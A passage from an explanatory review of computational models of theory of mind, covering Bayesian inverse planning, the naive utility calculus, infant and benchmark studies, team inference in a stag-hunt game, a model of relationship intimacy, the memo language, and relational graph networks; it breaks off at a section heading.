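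Belief and desire have to be inferred together here. Suppose looking round the corner takes 2 units of effort and the student values the Mexican truck 5 units above the Korean one. Then looking is worthwhile if he thinks there is more than a 40% chance of finding it, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. If he values it only 2.5 units more, he must be more than 80% sure. An observer who sees him look can conclude that he wants Mexican food very much, or that he is confident it is there, or some of each. Further evidence about his desire also changes what the observer should think he believed.

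### The student and the food trucks

In the first experiment, 16 participants watched animations of scenes like this one. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first thought was in the far spot. The analysis covered 73 scenes. In the second experiment, 176 people recruited online inferred the state of the world instead. They saw the path an agent took to find lunch and judged which of three food carts was in which hall. The agent liked cart A best, then B, then C. Each cart was in a different hall, A and B could be closed, and only the agent could see the carts.

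On one path he looks into the north hall, goes to the west hall, and then returns to the north. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that B was in the north, A in the west and C in the east. He left the north hall, so his favourite was not open there. He came back without trying the east hall, so he must have found his favourite closed in the west.

The table shows how closely the full model and three rivals correlate with people's judgements. One rival assumes that the agent's beliefs are always true, and another assumes that walking takes no effort. The third does not model minds and predicts judgements from the direction of movement, using weights fitted to people's answers.

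| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing one part of the model also worsens its predictions about the others. The version in which beliefs are always true does worse on desires as well, since a student who knew that the Mexican truck was absent would have had no reason to walk past the Korean one. Movement cues predict beliefs in the first experiment as well as the full model does, but Baker and colleagues point out that the cue-based predictions fall into two clusters and miss the gradations in people's answers. They also had to fit the cues separately to each experiment, using 10 weights in the first and 48 in the second.

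The full model also predicts people's ratings of desire less finely than the figure of 0.91 suggests. The 73 scenes fall into seven types, such as "goes straight to the near truck" and "checks, then comes back". Within a type, the model's predictions for individual scenes are almost unrelated to people's ratings of desire. Those ratings hardly varied within a type, so the model is not missing much, but the test is closer to seven cases than to 73. For beliefs, the model did predict some of the differences within types.

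People can also infer someone's state of mind from what they leave behind, such as a chewed pencil or an open door. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* extends the approach to such cases with a model that first reconstructs what the absent person probably did and then infers their state of mind. The model matched people's judgements better than a simple cue-based account.

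### The cost of computing

The computation needed to consider every possible belief, desire and situation grows quickly as problems get larger. In the second food-truck experiment, there were six ways to place the carts and four combinations of open and closed, which made 24 possible worlds. With four carts, one of them always open, there would be 192 worlds, and with six there would be 23,040. The agent's belief assigns a probability to each world, and the observer has to consider many such beliefs, each with its own plan. Finding the best plan for a partially observable problem is intractable in general.

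Baker and colleagues accept this but reply that their theory is at Marr's computational level, so they do not claim that people consider every combination. An observer could guess the student's desires, use that guess to revise one about his beliefs, and keep alternating between the two. Approximate planning programs can already handle problems with millions of states.

This protects the theory of human judgement, but engineers still need approximations that are good enough in situations where nobody can check them against the exact answer. Some of the beliefs that people attribute to each other may also be hard to express in this form. Baker and colleagues give the example of Harold, who believes that the morning star is beautiful but not nearly as beautiful as Julie wants him to think she is. They leave open whether their models can be extended to such beliefs.

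### Who supplies the goals?

In both studies the experimenters decided in advance what the agent could want, what it could do and what each action would cost, so the models did not have to discover, for instance, that food trucks matter to a hungry student. This is partly fair, because the participants also saw the goals on the screen or read about them in the instructions. Nobody told them the costs, but Baker and colleagues defend giving these to the model, arguing that people plausibly make the same assumptions.

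The objection still counts against the claim that such models amount to social competence. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), who include Tenenbaum and Saxe, raise it from within the tradition in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. They observe that every probabilistic model so far describes a particular agent doing a particular task. A model of a student choosing among food trucks is no more a theory of mind than a circuit diagram is the theory of electromagnetism. Such models also mix in knowledge unrelated to minds, such as the fact that people cannot walk through walls.

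One proposal treats theory of mind as a small programming language. Psychologists already use one, called memo, which has commands such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". A programmer can combine these to describe any number of people with any depth of beliefs about beliefs, and the language computes the probabilities. The fixed commands and their rules are the theory, and each program applies it to one situation. A version of the language that cannot express false beliefs might describe how a three-year-old thinks about other people.

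This answers the complaint that researchers start from scratch every time. Someone still has to write the program for each new scene, however, and the prototype from Tenenbaum's group uses a language model for that step.

### Weighing costs against rewards

Inverse planning works with any set of goals and costs. The naive utility calculus is a more specific claim about which ones people use. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that from early childhood people assume that others choose what brings them the most reward for the least cost. "Naive" here means that it is an everyday theory, which people hold without having studied anything. The utility of a plan is the reward at the end minus the sum of the costs on the way:

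U(plan) = R(final state) − Σ C(actions)

Observers assume that others choose plans by the softmax rule, and they use Bayes' rule to infer the rewards and costs from those choices. Rewards and costs can differ from person to person. For example, some people like biscuits more than others do, and some find walking harder.

The theory predicts how much a choice reveals. If someone climbs to a high shelf for an orange when there is an apple within reach, they must really want the orange. If they take the apple, they may still prefer oranges but not enough to climb, so an observer learns little. Refusing a favour reveals more when the favour is easy. Someone who refuses an easy favour probably doesn't care, but refusing a difficult one could mean many things.

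Children seem to follow this logic. In one experiment, five-year-olds saw a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally near, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The puppet had picked each treat once, but the children said it liked crackers better. In another experiment, one puppet preferred crackers and a second liked both treats equally. Both took cookies from a low box and left crackers on a high one. When asked which puppet could not climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

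Two-year-olds used similar reasoning to judge character. They saw one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another start it only after several tries. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children still preferred to play with the competent puppet, but judged the other one nicer.

Flexibility is a problem here too. A hiker on a steep hill may be putting up with the climb for the view, or may enjoy the climb itself. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are unpleasant and outcomes are rewarding, and look for another explanation only when that one fails. This is plausible, but researchers would have to measure how strong the default is before it could rule anything out.

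### But people are not rational

A large body of research in psychology and behavioural economics shows that people do not maximise expected utility. They misjudge probabilities, plan badly and act against their own interests. A method that assumes people choose sensibly therefore seems to start from a false premise.

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply that the naive utility calculus describes how people think others act rather than how they really act. Intuitive ideas about physics are also wrong in places, yet people use them successfully every day. Baker and colleagues add that walking towards food, unlike choosing between lotteries, is an ancient and simple task, and people may well be efficient at it. They also argue that irrational behaviour surprises us because we expect others to be rational.

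These replies work well for a theory of human judgement, but they are less reassuring for someone building a machine, because a model that reproduces people's assumptions will also reproduce their errors. In an example from Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, a friend wants to do us a small favour but plans badly and fails, and we wrongly conclude that they don't value us. The β in the softmax rule helps only a little, because it treats the actor's mistakes as random, while many real mistakes are systematic. Handling those would require a better model of planning, which Bayes' rule could invert in the same way.

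There is also less evidence about behaviour that is inconsistent with a rational agent. In the first food-truck experiment, Baker and colleagues generated 78 scenes and left out five because they showed such behaviour. People meet behaviour like this in real life and usually try to explain it.

### What infants expect

Some reasoning about goals and costs seems to begin before children can speak. Infants cannot answer questions, so researchers usually measure how long they look at a scene, assuming that infants look longer at something they did not expect.

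In one such study, infants watched an agent hop over a barrier to reach another agent until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the agent kept hopping than when it moved in a straight line, as though they expected it to take the easier route once it was available. Other studies found similar expectations in infants between six and twelve months old, even when the agents were flat moving shapes. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) had already applied an early version of inverse planning to inferences of this kind.

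An infant could pass these tests with a simple preference for short paths, without any idea of effort. Some results count against this explanation. In one study, an adult switched on a toy lamp with her head, and infants copied this more often if her hands had been free than if they had been busy. They seem to have reasoned that someone with free hands must have had a purpose in using her head. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues still say that answering the question requires experiments in which path length, time and energy conflict.

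They also cite studies in which infants in their first year prefer characters who help others over those who hinder them. If a character makes the effort to push someone up a hill, helping must be worth that effort to it. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modelled such judgements by giving one agent a goal that depends on another's. But this part of the infant evidence has weakened. ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories, later repeated the original experiment with several hundred infants, who chose the helper only about half the time, as expected by chance.

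### Infant scenes for neural networks

Developmental psychologists and AI researchers have turned these experiments into tests for machines. The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) consists of simple animations. In each test, the system first sees eight short scenes that show how an agent behaves, then a final scene that is either plausible or implausible for that agent, and it has to tell which. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) sorts the tasks by the expectation they test:

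- agents act efficiently unless there is evidence that they don't
- an agent goes on preferring the object it chose before
- different agents can have different preferences
- agents go for a goal they can reach over one they cannot
- agents take intermediate steps, such as removing an obstacle, to reach a goal

The benchmark's training scenes differ from its test scenes, so a system has to combine what it has learned. The first neural networks tested on it, including one with a design inspired by theory of mind, did well on new examples of the training tasks but did not generalize to the test tasks. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues then gave the benchmark to 11-month-old infants and three neural networks. The infants' looking times showed that they expected agents to be rational and to have goals, but the networks did not capture these expectations.

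AGENT, a second benchmark from 2021, uses three-dimensional animations and adds hidden obstacles and trade-offs between effort and reward. Tianmin Shu and colleagues, who built it, compared a model based on inverse planning with a neural network designed for theory of mind. They concluded that to reach human level on these tests, a system needs some representation of how agents plan, which it could either learn or have built in.

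A later Bayesian model of BIB, presented in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, learns an agent's habits and preferences from the eight introductory scenes and uses them to judge the ninth. Its designers built in the idea that agents have goals and preferences, which is much of what the benchmark tests. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, instead trained a transformer that takes video as input. It came closer to the infants' responses than earlier networks had, but its pattern of errors still gave cause for doubt.

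Scores improved from one type of network to the next, which suggests that the early failures were at least partly due to the particular networks used. All of them were small by today's standards and learned from the benchmark's own animations, so their scores are poor evidence about how a large model trained on general video and text would do.

They are better evidence about learning from little data, where the most recent results are mixed. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) tested two small language models, one trained on 10 million words of the kind of speech that children hear and the other on 100 million, on 19 reasoning tasks modelled on classic experiments in child psychology. The model trained on more text did better on several tasks about causes and physical events, but tasks about other people's beliefs remained difficult. Children have an advantage over these models because they can see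 the people who are talking to them.

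## Extending probabilistic models to groups and relationships

The aliens in the maze and the student at the food trucks act alone. Most social situations involve at least two people who respond to each other, but the basic inverse planning formula compares only one person's actions with that person's goals. Researchers have extended it to include more minds and the relationships between them.

### Why more minds are harder

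Suppose Ann and Ben are walking towards each other in a narrow corridor. Ann's best step depends on which way Ben will step, which depends on what he expects her to do, and so on. Walls and food trucks do not create this problem because they do not react to anyone's plans.

Game theorists usually deal with this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody would gain by changing only their own. *Theory of Minds*, by Michael Shum, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Michael Littman and Joshua Tenenbaum, gives reasons why an observer cannot rely on equilibria. Repeated games often have a huge number of equilibria, with no clear way to choose between them. Equilibria do not explain people who accept a worse result for themselves to help someone else. Ample evidence also shows that equilibria are a poor guide to how people behave and judge others.

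A common alternative is level-K reasoning. A level-0 player ignores everyone else and may move at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level-1 players, and so on up to some level K. This ends the regress, but every player above level 0 still pursues only their own interest, so they will not cooperate when cooperating is worse for them.

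With two people, an observer only has to decide whether each is cooperating or competing, but with three, the observer also has to decide who is cooperating with whom, because two people may work together to beat the third. Three people can form teams in five ways: all together, any of three pairs with one person left out, or everyone alone. Four people can form teams in 15 ways, five people in 52, and ten people in 115,975. These counts do not include what each person believes about the others' alliances.

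### Building teams from three operations

Shum's team handles this with a representation called Composable Team Hierarchies. It starts from a stochastic game, which is a Markov decision problem with several agents who act at the same time and have their own rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action in each state. The simplest policies ignore the other agents, like a level-0 player. Three operations build more complex ones:

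- **Best response** takes a game with one agent and returns the policy that earns that agent the most.
- **Joint planning** takes a game with several agents and treats them as one "team-agent" that controls all of them and adds up their rewards. Each member then plays their part in the team's best plan.
- **Replace** takes some agents whose policies are already settled and makes them part of the environment. The remaining agents can then plan around them as they would plan around a moving obstacle.

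For a team J, joint planning gives each combination of the members' actions, a_J, the value

Q(s, a_J) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_J) × [ Σ Rⱼ + δ × max Q(s′, a′_J) ]

The outer sum runs over the possible next states s′, and T is the probability of reaching each one. The inner sum adds up the members' rewards, and δ makes later rewards count for less. Best response uses the same formula with one member.

Joint planning and best response each take a game and produce policies. Replace takes policies and produces a smaller game, which the other two can then use, so a modeller can nest the operations as deeply as required. Suppose A suspects that B and C are working together against him. The modeller starts with a simple version of A who ignores the others. Replace builds this simple A into the environment, which leaves a game for B and C, and joint planning finds their best plan. Replace then builds B and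 C, following that plan, into the environment of the original game, and best response finds what the real A should do. Level-K reasoning is the special case that uses only best response and replace.

An observer can run this in reverse, as in ordinary inverse planning, but to infer a hierarchy instead of a goal. Because hierarchies can be arbitrarily deep, the observer has to cap the number of levels or give deeper hierarchies lower priors.

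### The stag hunt

Shum's team tested the idea with a grid game in which three hunters chase two stags and two hares. A hunter who steps onto a hare's square catches it and earns one point. The hares stay still, but the stags run away from nearby hunters, so hunters have to corner them. At least two hunters must step onto a stag's square at the same moment to catch it, and they split 20 points. The game ends as soon as anyone catches anything.

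A made-up example shows how a single step can be evidence of a team. Suppose two hunters who plan together have an 80% chance of catching a stag, while a hunter who acts alone has a 5% chance that someone else happens to turn up. Heading for the stag is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16 points to the team and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the lone hunter, and the hare is worth 1 in both cases. With β = 1, a team member almost always steps towards the stag, and a lone hunter does so 38% of the time. If the observer starts out thinking both explanations equally likely, one step towards the stag makes a team about 73% likely. A later step towards the hare reduces that to almost zero, because a team member would hardly ever take it.

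Thirty-seven people in the United States watched nine scenes of this game, a few moves at a time. In the first experiment, they judged at three points in each scene how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. In the second, they predicted each hunter's next move. The table compares their average answers with the models' answers. R is the correlation, and the error is the typical distance between model and human answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

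| Model | Who is cooperating: R | Error | Next move: R | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over possible hierarchies | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Single most likely hierarchy | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Level-K | not tested | not tested | 0.38 | 0.41 |

Averaging over possible hierarchies matched people better than choosing the most likely one, at least for judgements about teams, which suggests that people keep several possibilities in mind. People's judgements also changed when the model's did. In one scene, A seems to be following B to the stag but then turns back for a hare, and that one reversal flipped the judgements of both people and the model.

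The model's judgements were closer to 0 and 1 than people's, and people took longer to become confident. In one scene, though, people were quicker than the model to see two hunters as a team. The model started with equal priors, and raising its prior on cooperation brought its judgements closer to people's in that scene, but Shum's team made this adjustment after seeing the results.

The poor performance of level-K is good evidence that people expect others to plan together, but weaker evidence that people invert a plan. Hunters who cooperate in this game have to converge on the same stag, so an observer who treated converging hunters as a team might do well too. Shum's team argued that the varied layouts make this shortcut less likely to work, but did not compare their model with one that uses it. They proposed later experiments with doors, or with hunters who can block each other, where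 teammates would not need to converge. Their completed experiments used only hierarchies of depth one, so they did not test whether people follow a plot like the one against A.

### Larger groups

*Theory of Minds* acknowledges that the method scales poorly as agents are added. Its proposed remedies include ignoring individual minds in large groups and using outward signs of membership, such as clothing or language, to rule out most possible alliances. People seem to use such signs, which makes the problem much smaller but can also introduce bias.

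The three operations also cannot easily express norms, punishment or dislike, and they assume that teams already exist. On the first day of kindergarten, nobody has a team yet, and a child has to work out whom to approach.

In *Too Many Cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues have the participants make the same kind of inference as the stag hunt's outside observer. With their method, Bayesian Delegation, each agent infers which sub-task the others are working on. Agents can then work together on one sub-task or divide the work, without anyone in charge. This comes closer to functional theory of mind, since the agents use what they infer to coordinate.

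### Three things a relationship can be

In the stag hunt, a relationship means being on the same team and ends with the game, whereas friends remain friends even when they are doing nothing together. Chen and colleagues distinguish three aspects of lasting relationships that models can represent.

A probabilistic model of relationships can represent whether two people are connected at all, which matters for learning about networks and groups. It can also represent how much one person values the other's welfare. *Help or Hinder* does this by making one agent's goal depend on another's. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes each agent by its own reward and a number for its altruism, and infers both from the behaviour of several groups. Seeing the same person in different company could help to separate altruism from the person's own reward. Someone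 who carries boxes for a friend may like the friend or like carrying boxes, and watching them with a stranger would give some evidence of which.

The last aspect is shared expectations about what people in a given relationship do together. Colleagues may care a great deal about each other's success and still not drink from the same cup. Chen and colleagues focus on these expectations, particularly on how formal or intimate a relationship is.

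### Discomfort as a cost

Chen and colleagues treat a relationship as a feature of the environment, much like a wall. A wall makes some routes more tiring, and a formal relationship makes some actions more awkward. The cost of an action is therefore

cost = effort + discomfort

In a crowded conference hall, for example, the shortest way to the water may mean squeezing past strangers, so a longer walk can cost less overall. Discomfort depends on the action and on the pair:

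discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here I is intimacy, from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the most intimate. Risk is how much the action exposes people to each other, whoever they are. The exponent γ sets how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort. For a pair with I = 0.5, half of the discomfort remains if γ is 1, and a quarter if γ is 2.

The model also merges the two people into a single planner, which Chen and colleagues call a "we-agent". Like the similar team-agent of joint planning, it avoids the regress because a single planner does not have to guess its own intentions. They justify this by pointing out that couples and close friends already know what suits them both and do not negotiate every bite. However, a we-agent cannot represent two people who want different things. If Alice hates sharing food but does it to please Bob, the model cannot capture her reluctance. Chen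 and colleagues accept that cases of reluctance or missing consent would need separate beliefs for each partner.

### The burrito in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Biting from the same burrito has a risk of 0.8 and takes no extra effort. Fetching a knife has no risk and takes 0.3 in effort. The pair eats the burrito either way, so the reward is the same and only risk and effort matter. Let γ be 1 and β be 5.

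For a formal pair with intimacy 0.1, biting from the same burrito costs 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 0.42 more than fetching the knife. The softmax rule gives the probability of sharing bites as

1 / (1 + exp(5 × 0.42)) ≈ 0.11

For a close pair with intimacy 0.9, sharing bites has a cost of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is 0.22 less than using the knife, so the probability that they share bites is about 0.75. An onlooker who at first thinks both kinds of pair are equally likely would, after seeing shared bites, be 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.11) ≈ 87% confident that the pair is close.

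If the nearest knife is at another truck and fetching it takes 0.8 in effort, the formal pair shares bites 60% of the time and the close pair 97%. The onlooker should then be only about 62% sure that the pair is close.

The same model can infer desire when the relationship is known. Add the option of walking away, with a utility of zero, and let the burrito be worth either 0.2 or 1 to the pair, with equal priors. Using the knife again lowers utility by 0.3. If the formal pair share bites, the probability that they wanted the burrito badly rises from 50% to 71%. If the close pair do so, it rises only to 58%, because they don't much mind sharing and might do it for a burrito they hardly care about.

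### Six experiments

Chen and colleagues wrote 16 stories about food and 16 about other kinds of closeness. Each story ended with the pair going without, making an effort to avoid close contact, or accepting the contact. Before and after reading the ending, participants rated whatever they had not been told, and the researchers compared the change in each rating with the model's prediction. The researchers preregistered all six experiments, publishing their plans in advance.

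| Study | Stories | Participants were told | Participants judged | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Food | Relationship, effort | Desire | 481 |
| 1b | Food | Relationship | Desire, effort | 237 |
| 2a | Food | Desire, effort | Relationship | 239 |
| 2b | Food | Desire | Relationship, effort | 120 |
| 3a | Other | Relationship | Desire, effort | 239 |
| 3b | Other | Desire | Relationship, effort | 238 |

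"Effort" here means how hard it was to avoid close contact, which depended on things like how far away the knives were. A language model supplied the actions the pair could have chosen instead and scored each one for effort, risk and how well it met the pair's goal.

People's answers followed the pattern from the burrito example. Sharing was stronger evidence of desire when the relationship was formal, and refusing to share was stronger evidence of indifference when it was intimate. In the third study, people drew the same kinds of inference from stories about contact with another person's body or belongings (a borrowed lip balm), physical closeness (two people in one sleeping bag) and privacy (comparing salaries).

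Chen and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced versions to find out which parts accounted for its predictions. The "vanilla" model is standard inverse planning without discomfort. The "discomfort-only" model leaves out reward and effort, so it simply treats risky contact as a sign of a close relationship. The full model's predictions correlated with average judgements at 0.991, 0.987 and 0.988 in the three studies. Given the variation between participants, the highest correlations one could expect were 0.997, 0.997 and 0.996. The vanilla model's judgements about desire hardly changed with the relationship. The discomfort-only model's judgements about intimacy changed in the right direction but did not depend on hunger or missing knives.

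The model also generalized from food to the other stories. With the weights on reward, effort and discomfort that Chen and colleagues estimated from the food experiments, the correlation for the other stories was 0.977, compared with 0.988 for weights fitted to those stories. This is reassuring, since the weights and γ varied a great deal when they fitted each experiment separately, with γ ranging from 0.32 to 3.10.

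### How much the fits prove

The correlations make the model look stronger than its comparison with the reduced models justifies. The vanilla model was easy to beat in three of the six experiments because it has no variable for the relationship and so could not infer one.

Chen and colleagues also departed from their plan in two important ways. They had planned to judge the models mainly by held-out likelihood, which measures how probable a model makes each person's answers to stories not used to fit it. Instead, they made correlation with average answers the main measure. They also changed the model after seeing where it went wrong, giving extra weight to alternatives relevant to the question when the pair's action was surprising.

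Without that change, the full model did no better than the vanilla model on likelihood in studies 1b and 3a. With it, the full model did better in both, but its predictions became slightly worse in study 3b. In study 2a, where participants judged the relationship, the full model had a small advantage over the direct cue with or without the change, at 0.08 units of log-likelihood per participant. Its advantage over the vanilla model in that study was more than 50 times as large.

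Chen and colleagues reasonably reply that likelihood is a poor measure of how judgements change between conditions, which is what interests them. Individual answers varied so much that differences between stories and conditions accounted for only 24% to 50% of the variation, depending on the question. A model can therefore capture an important shift in the average but barely improve predictions of individual answers. The shifts are also visible in people's ratings without any model. So there is strong evidence that people treat relationship, desire and effort as competing explanations, but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

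How much people value each other could also explain the effects attributed to intimacy. People say they are more comfortable sharing cups or cutlery with someone they value, even an honest stranger. Joshua Tybur and colleagues suggest that the benefits of a good partner outweigh the risk of infection. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who value each other are more often close, and that closeness makes contact less unpleasant. Their model treats value and closeness separately, so researchers could use it to compare the two explanations, but these experiments did not do so.

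All the participants lived in the United States and read about familiar American situations, and the language model that supplied the alternatives came from an American company. In some cultures, eating from the same dish or mentioning a salary is normal between people who hardly know each other. Chen and colleagues expect the risk of each action to differ between cultures, but they expect the idea that closeness reduces discomfort to apply more generally. They leave rank and institutional roles, such as doctor and patient, to later work.

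### A language for any number of minds

The stag hunt and the burrito each needed their own model. Chandra and colleagues propose that memo, the small programming language introduced in the previous section, describes what all such models have in common.

They begin with the limits of a Bayesian network, the usual diagram of uncertain causes and effects. A network has a fixed number of nodes, so one built to describe Alice cannot add Bob. It also cannot nest one inference inside another, which "Alice thinks that Bob thinks" requires. A general probabilistic programming language can do both, but it also allows nonsensical models.

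In their example, Ali picks a bar by weighing its quality against the walk, and Zoe wants to meet him but does not know where he will go. Suppose quality minus distance is 2 for the Tavern and 1 for the Arms. With β = 1, Ali picks the Tavern 73% of the time. In memo, the programmer uses the command "thinks" to put this model of Ali inside the model of Zoe. If meeting him is worth 10 to her, she expects 7.3 from the Tavern and 2.7 from the Arms, so she nearly always goes to the Tavern, and they meet about 73% of the time.

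In a general-purpose language, a programmer can easily write a slightly different program in which Zoe goes to whichever bar Ali has actually chosen. That program runs and predicts that they almost always meet, as if Zoe could read his mind. It won't run in memo, because memo keeps track of which agent knows what. Chandra and colleagues regard such restrictions as the content of the theory, since they rule out what people take to be impossible for minds.

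One "thinks" command can contain another, so the same few commands can represent Zoe's beliefs about Ali's beliefs about Zoe. Programmers can also mix kinds of interaction. In one example, two agents compete while three others cooperate, and an observer infers what all five are thinking. Such combinations should also be able to express the team hierarchies from the stag hunt.

Knowledge about anything other than minds stays outside the memo language. Chandra and colleagues show this with a scene that psychologists have used with infants, in which an agent jumps over a hidden spot on its way to a goal. A separate physics program, which contains nothing about goals, simulates where each jump or walk would end. memo uses those results to infer that there is probably a wall, because nobody would make the effort to jump without one.

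Without "thinks", memo cannot express false beliefs. Chandra and colleagues call this version memo-junior. In a classic test, a child finds a pencil in a sweet box and is asked what a friend outside the room will expect to find in it. Three-year-olds say a pencil, and the closest program that memo-junior allows gives the same answer. In another test, an adult shows disgust at crackers and delight at raw broccoli, and even young children who prefer crackers give the adult the broccoli. memo-junior can express this because "wants" does not need a model inside a model. This may be one reason children understand other people's desires before their beliefs.

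### What the proposal still lacks

The proposal includes no new experiments on people. Chandra and colleagues show that a memo-like language can reproduce findings that psychologists already had, and they removed "thinks" from memo because three-year-olds were known to fail false-belief tests. They set aside the dispute over why children fail them. They also report that the 24 models in memo's documentation use "knows" 87 times and "thinks" 43 times, which they find consistent with the idea that knowledge is a more basic concept than belief. This support is even weaker, because scientists wrote those models for their own purposes and their word choices are poor evidence about children.

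Being able to express a situation in a model also doesn't guarantee that the model can be computed. memo's developers report on the project page, *memo*, that some models run at least 3,000 times faster than earlier versions. But the language works by enumerating possibilities, and their number still grows quickly as agents are added and react to one another. The most general formalism for agents who reason about each other's beliefs is often intractable, and Chandra and colleagues recommend memo partly because it lets programmers choose something simpler when the situation allows. That option does not make crowded, complicated situations easier to compute.

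Chandra and colleagues call their account a sketch and do not claim that memo is the best description of an adult's theory of mind. They also leave open whether knowledge about relationships and groups belongs to a theory of mind or to a separate "intuitive sociology" that works alongside it. The burrito model is consistent with either view. Chen and colleagues used memo to check the model's results, but they devised the discomfort formula themselves, and it is not part of the language. To support the proposal directly, researchers would need to find a case in which two candidate languages predict different judgements, and then ask people for theirs.

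## The case for relational neural networks

The stag-hunt and burrito models depend on formulas that researchers wrote by hand. With a relational neural network, the designer chooses only which entities can affect one another, and the network learns how from examples.

### How a graph network computes

Battaglia and colleagues give the general form. A graph has three parts:

- Nodes stand for the entities. Node i has attributes vᵢ, such as a person's position and speed.
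- Edges run one way, from a sender to a receiver, and show who can affect whom. Each edge has attributes e, such as "friend".
- A global attribute u describes the whole situation, such as the score in a football match.

A graph network takes in a graph and returns one with the same nodes and edges but new attributes. It does this in four stages:

1. **Edge update:** e′ = φᵉ(e, v_receiver, v_sender, u). The network computes a message for each edge from the edge, the two entities it joins and the global attribute.
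2. **Aggregation:** ēᵢ = Σ e′, summed over the edges that end at node i. Each entity adds up the messages it receives.
3. **Node update:** v′ᵢ = φᵛ(ēᵢ, vᵢ, u). Each entity's attributes change in response to that total.
4. **Global update:** u′ = φᵘ(Σ e′, Σ v′, u). The network pools all the messages and all the entities into a new description of the whole.

The three functions φ are usually small neural networks, and training adjusts them together until the output fits the examples. An average or a maximum can replace the sum, because both accept any number of messages and ignore their order. The designer uses whichever part of the output suits the question. The edges could show whether two people are friends, the nodes could show where each person will go next, and the global attribute could show whether the gathering is friendly.

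### One step by hand

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are standing along a wall, at 0, 4 and 6 metres. Ann and Ben like each other, Ben and Cara avoid each other, and Ann and Cara have never met. In this made-up example, the edge function has two cases:

- liking: message = 0.5 × (sender's position − receiver's position)
- avoiding: message = −2 / (sender's position − receiver's position)

A positive message pushes the receiver towards higher numbers. Liking pulls harder from a distance, and avoiding pushes harder close up.

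| Edge | Relation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Ben → Ann | liking | 0.5 × (4 − 0) = 2 |
| Ann → Ben | liking | 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2 |
| Cara → Ben | avoiding | −2 / (6 − 4) = −1 |
| Ben → Cara | avoiding | −2 / (4 − 6) = 1 |

The totals are 2 for Ann, −3 for Ben and 1 for Cara. If the node function adds half of each total to that person's old position, Ann moves to 1, Ben to 2.5 and Cara to 6.5. The global function might then average the distances they moved, here 1 metre, as a rough measure of how restless the group is.

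In a second pass, Ben is 1.5 metres from Ann, so his message to her is 0.75. Without Cara, he would have moved only to 3, and the message would have been 1. So Cara affects Ann's next move although no edge joins them. Information travels one edge per pass, so after three passes an entity can respond to others up to three edges away.

In a real graph network, the attributes are long lists of numbers, and the network has to learn its edge function from recordings of how people moved because nobody writes the two cases by hand.

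### New numbers and new arrangements

If Dev arrives and likes Ann, the graph gains a node for Dev and an edge from Ann to Dev. The edge function for liking already exists, so the network can compute Dev's move without further training. If Ann and Ben fall out, their edges change from "liking" to "avoiding", but the functions stay the same. The graph networks that handled twice as many physical objects relied on this reuse of functions.

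An ordinary fully connected network lacks this flexibility. Its input has a fixed length, so a network built for three people cannot take a fourth. It treats "Ann, Ben, Cara" and "Cara, Ben, Ann" as different inputs, and ten people can be listed in more than 3.6 million orders. A shared function also gets more training examples from each scene. Battaglia and colleagues point out that a scene with four balls, each joined to all the others by springs, contains twelve examples of how a spring acts on a ball.

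The benefit depends on the relation working the same way in the new group. This holds for springs, but someone who chats happily with one friend may go quiet in a group of ten. The global attribute can encode the group's size, but the network will learn how size affects the relation only if its training scenes include groups of different sizes.

### Relation networks

An influential simple version came from a team at DeepMind. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, proposed a relation network that considers every pair of objects and pools the results into one answer:

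answer = f( Σ g(oᵢ, oⱼ) )

The function g serves as the edge update and f as the global update, and there is no node update. A fully connected network would have to learn a separate copy of g for each pair.

"A simple neural network module for relational reasoning" (Santoro et al., 2017) tests a relation network on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders with questions such as whether any rubber object is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder. The network answered 95.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people and 68.5% for the best earlier system that had only the pictures and questions. Better tuning accounts for some of the gain, since the paper's own version of that earlier system reached 76.6%.

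A simpler test isolates the effect of the relational part. Santoro and colleagues drew pictures of six coloured shapes and asked questions about either a single shape or the relations between shapes, such as which shape is farthest from the grey one. They compared a relation network with fully connected layers, each placed after the same kind of image-processing network. Both versions scored above 94% on questions about single shapes. On the relational questions, the relation network again scored above 94%, but the fully connected version reached only 63%.

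Another of their experiments is closer to social perception. Ten balls rolled on a table, and invisible springs or rods connected some pairs. The network identified every connection correctly in 93% of new scenes from the balls' movements and colours alone, while a fully connected network of similar size did no better than chance. The researchers supplied the true connections during training. In a second task they supplied only the number of connected groups, and the network still counted the groups correctly in 95% of scenes, which would have been very hard without working out the connections.

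### Inferring the edges

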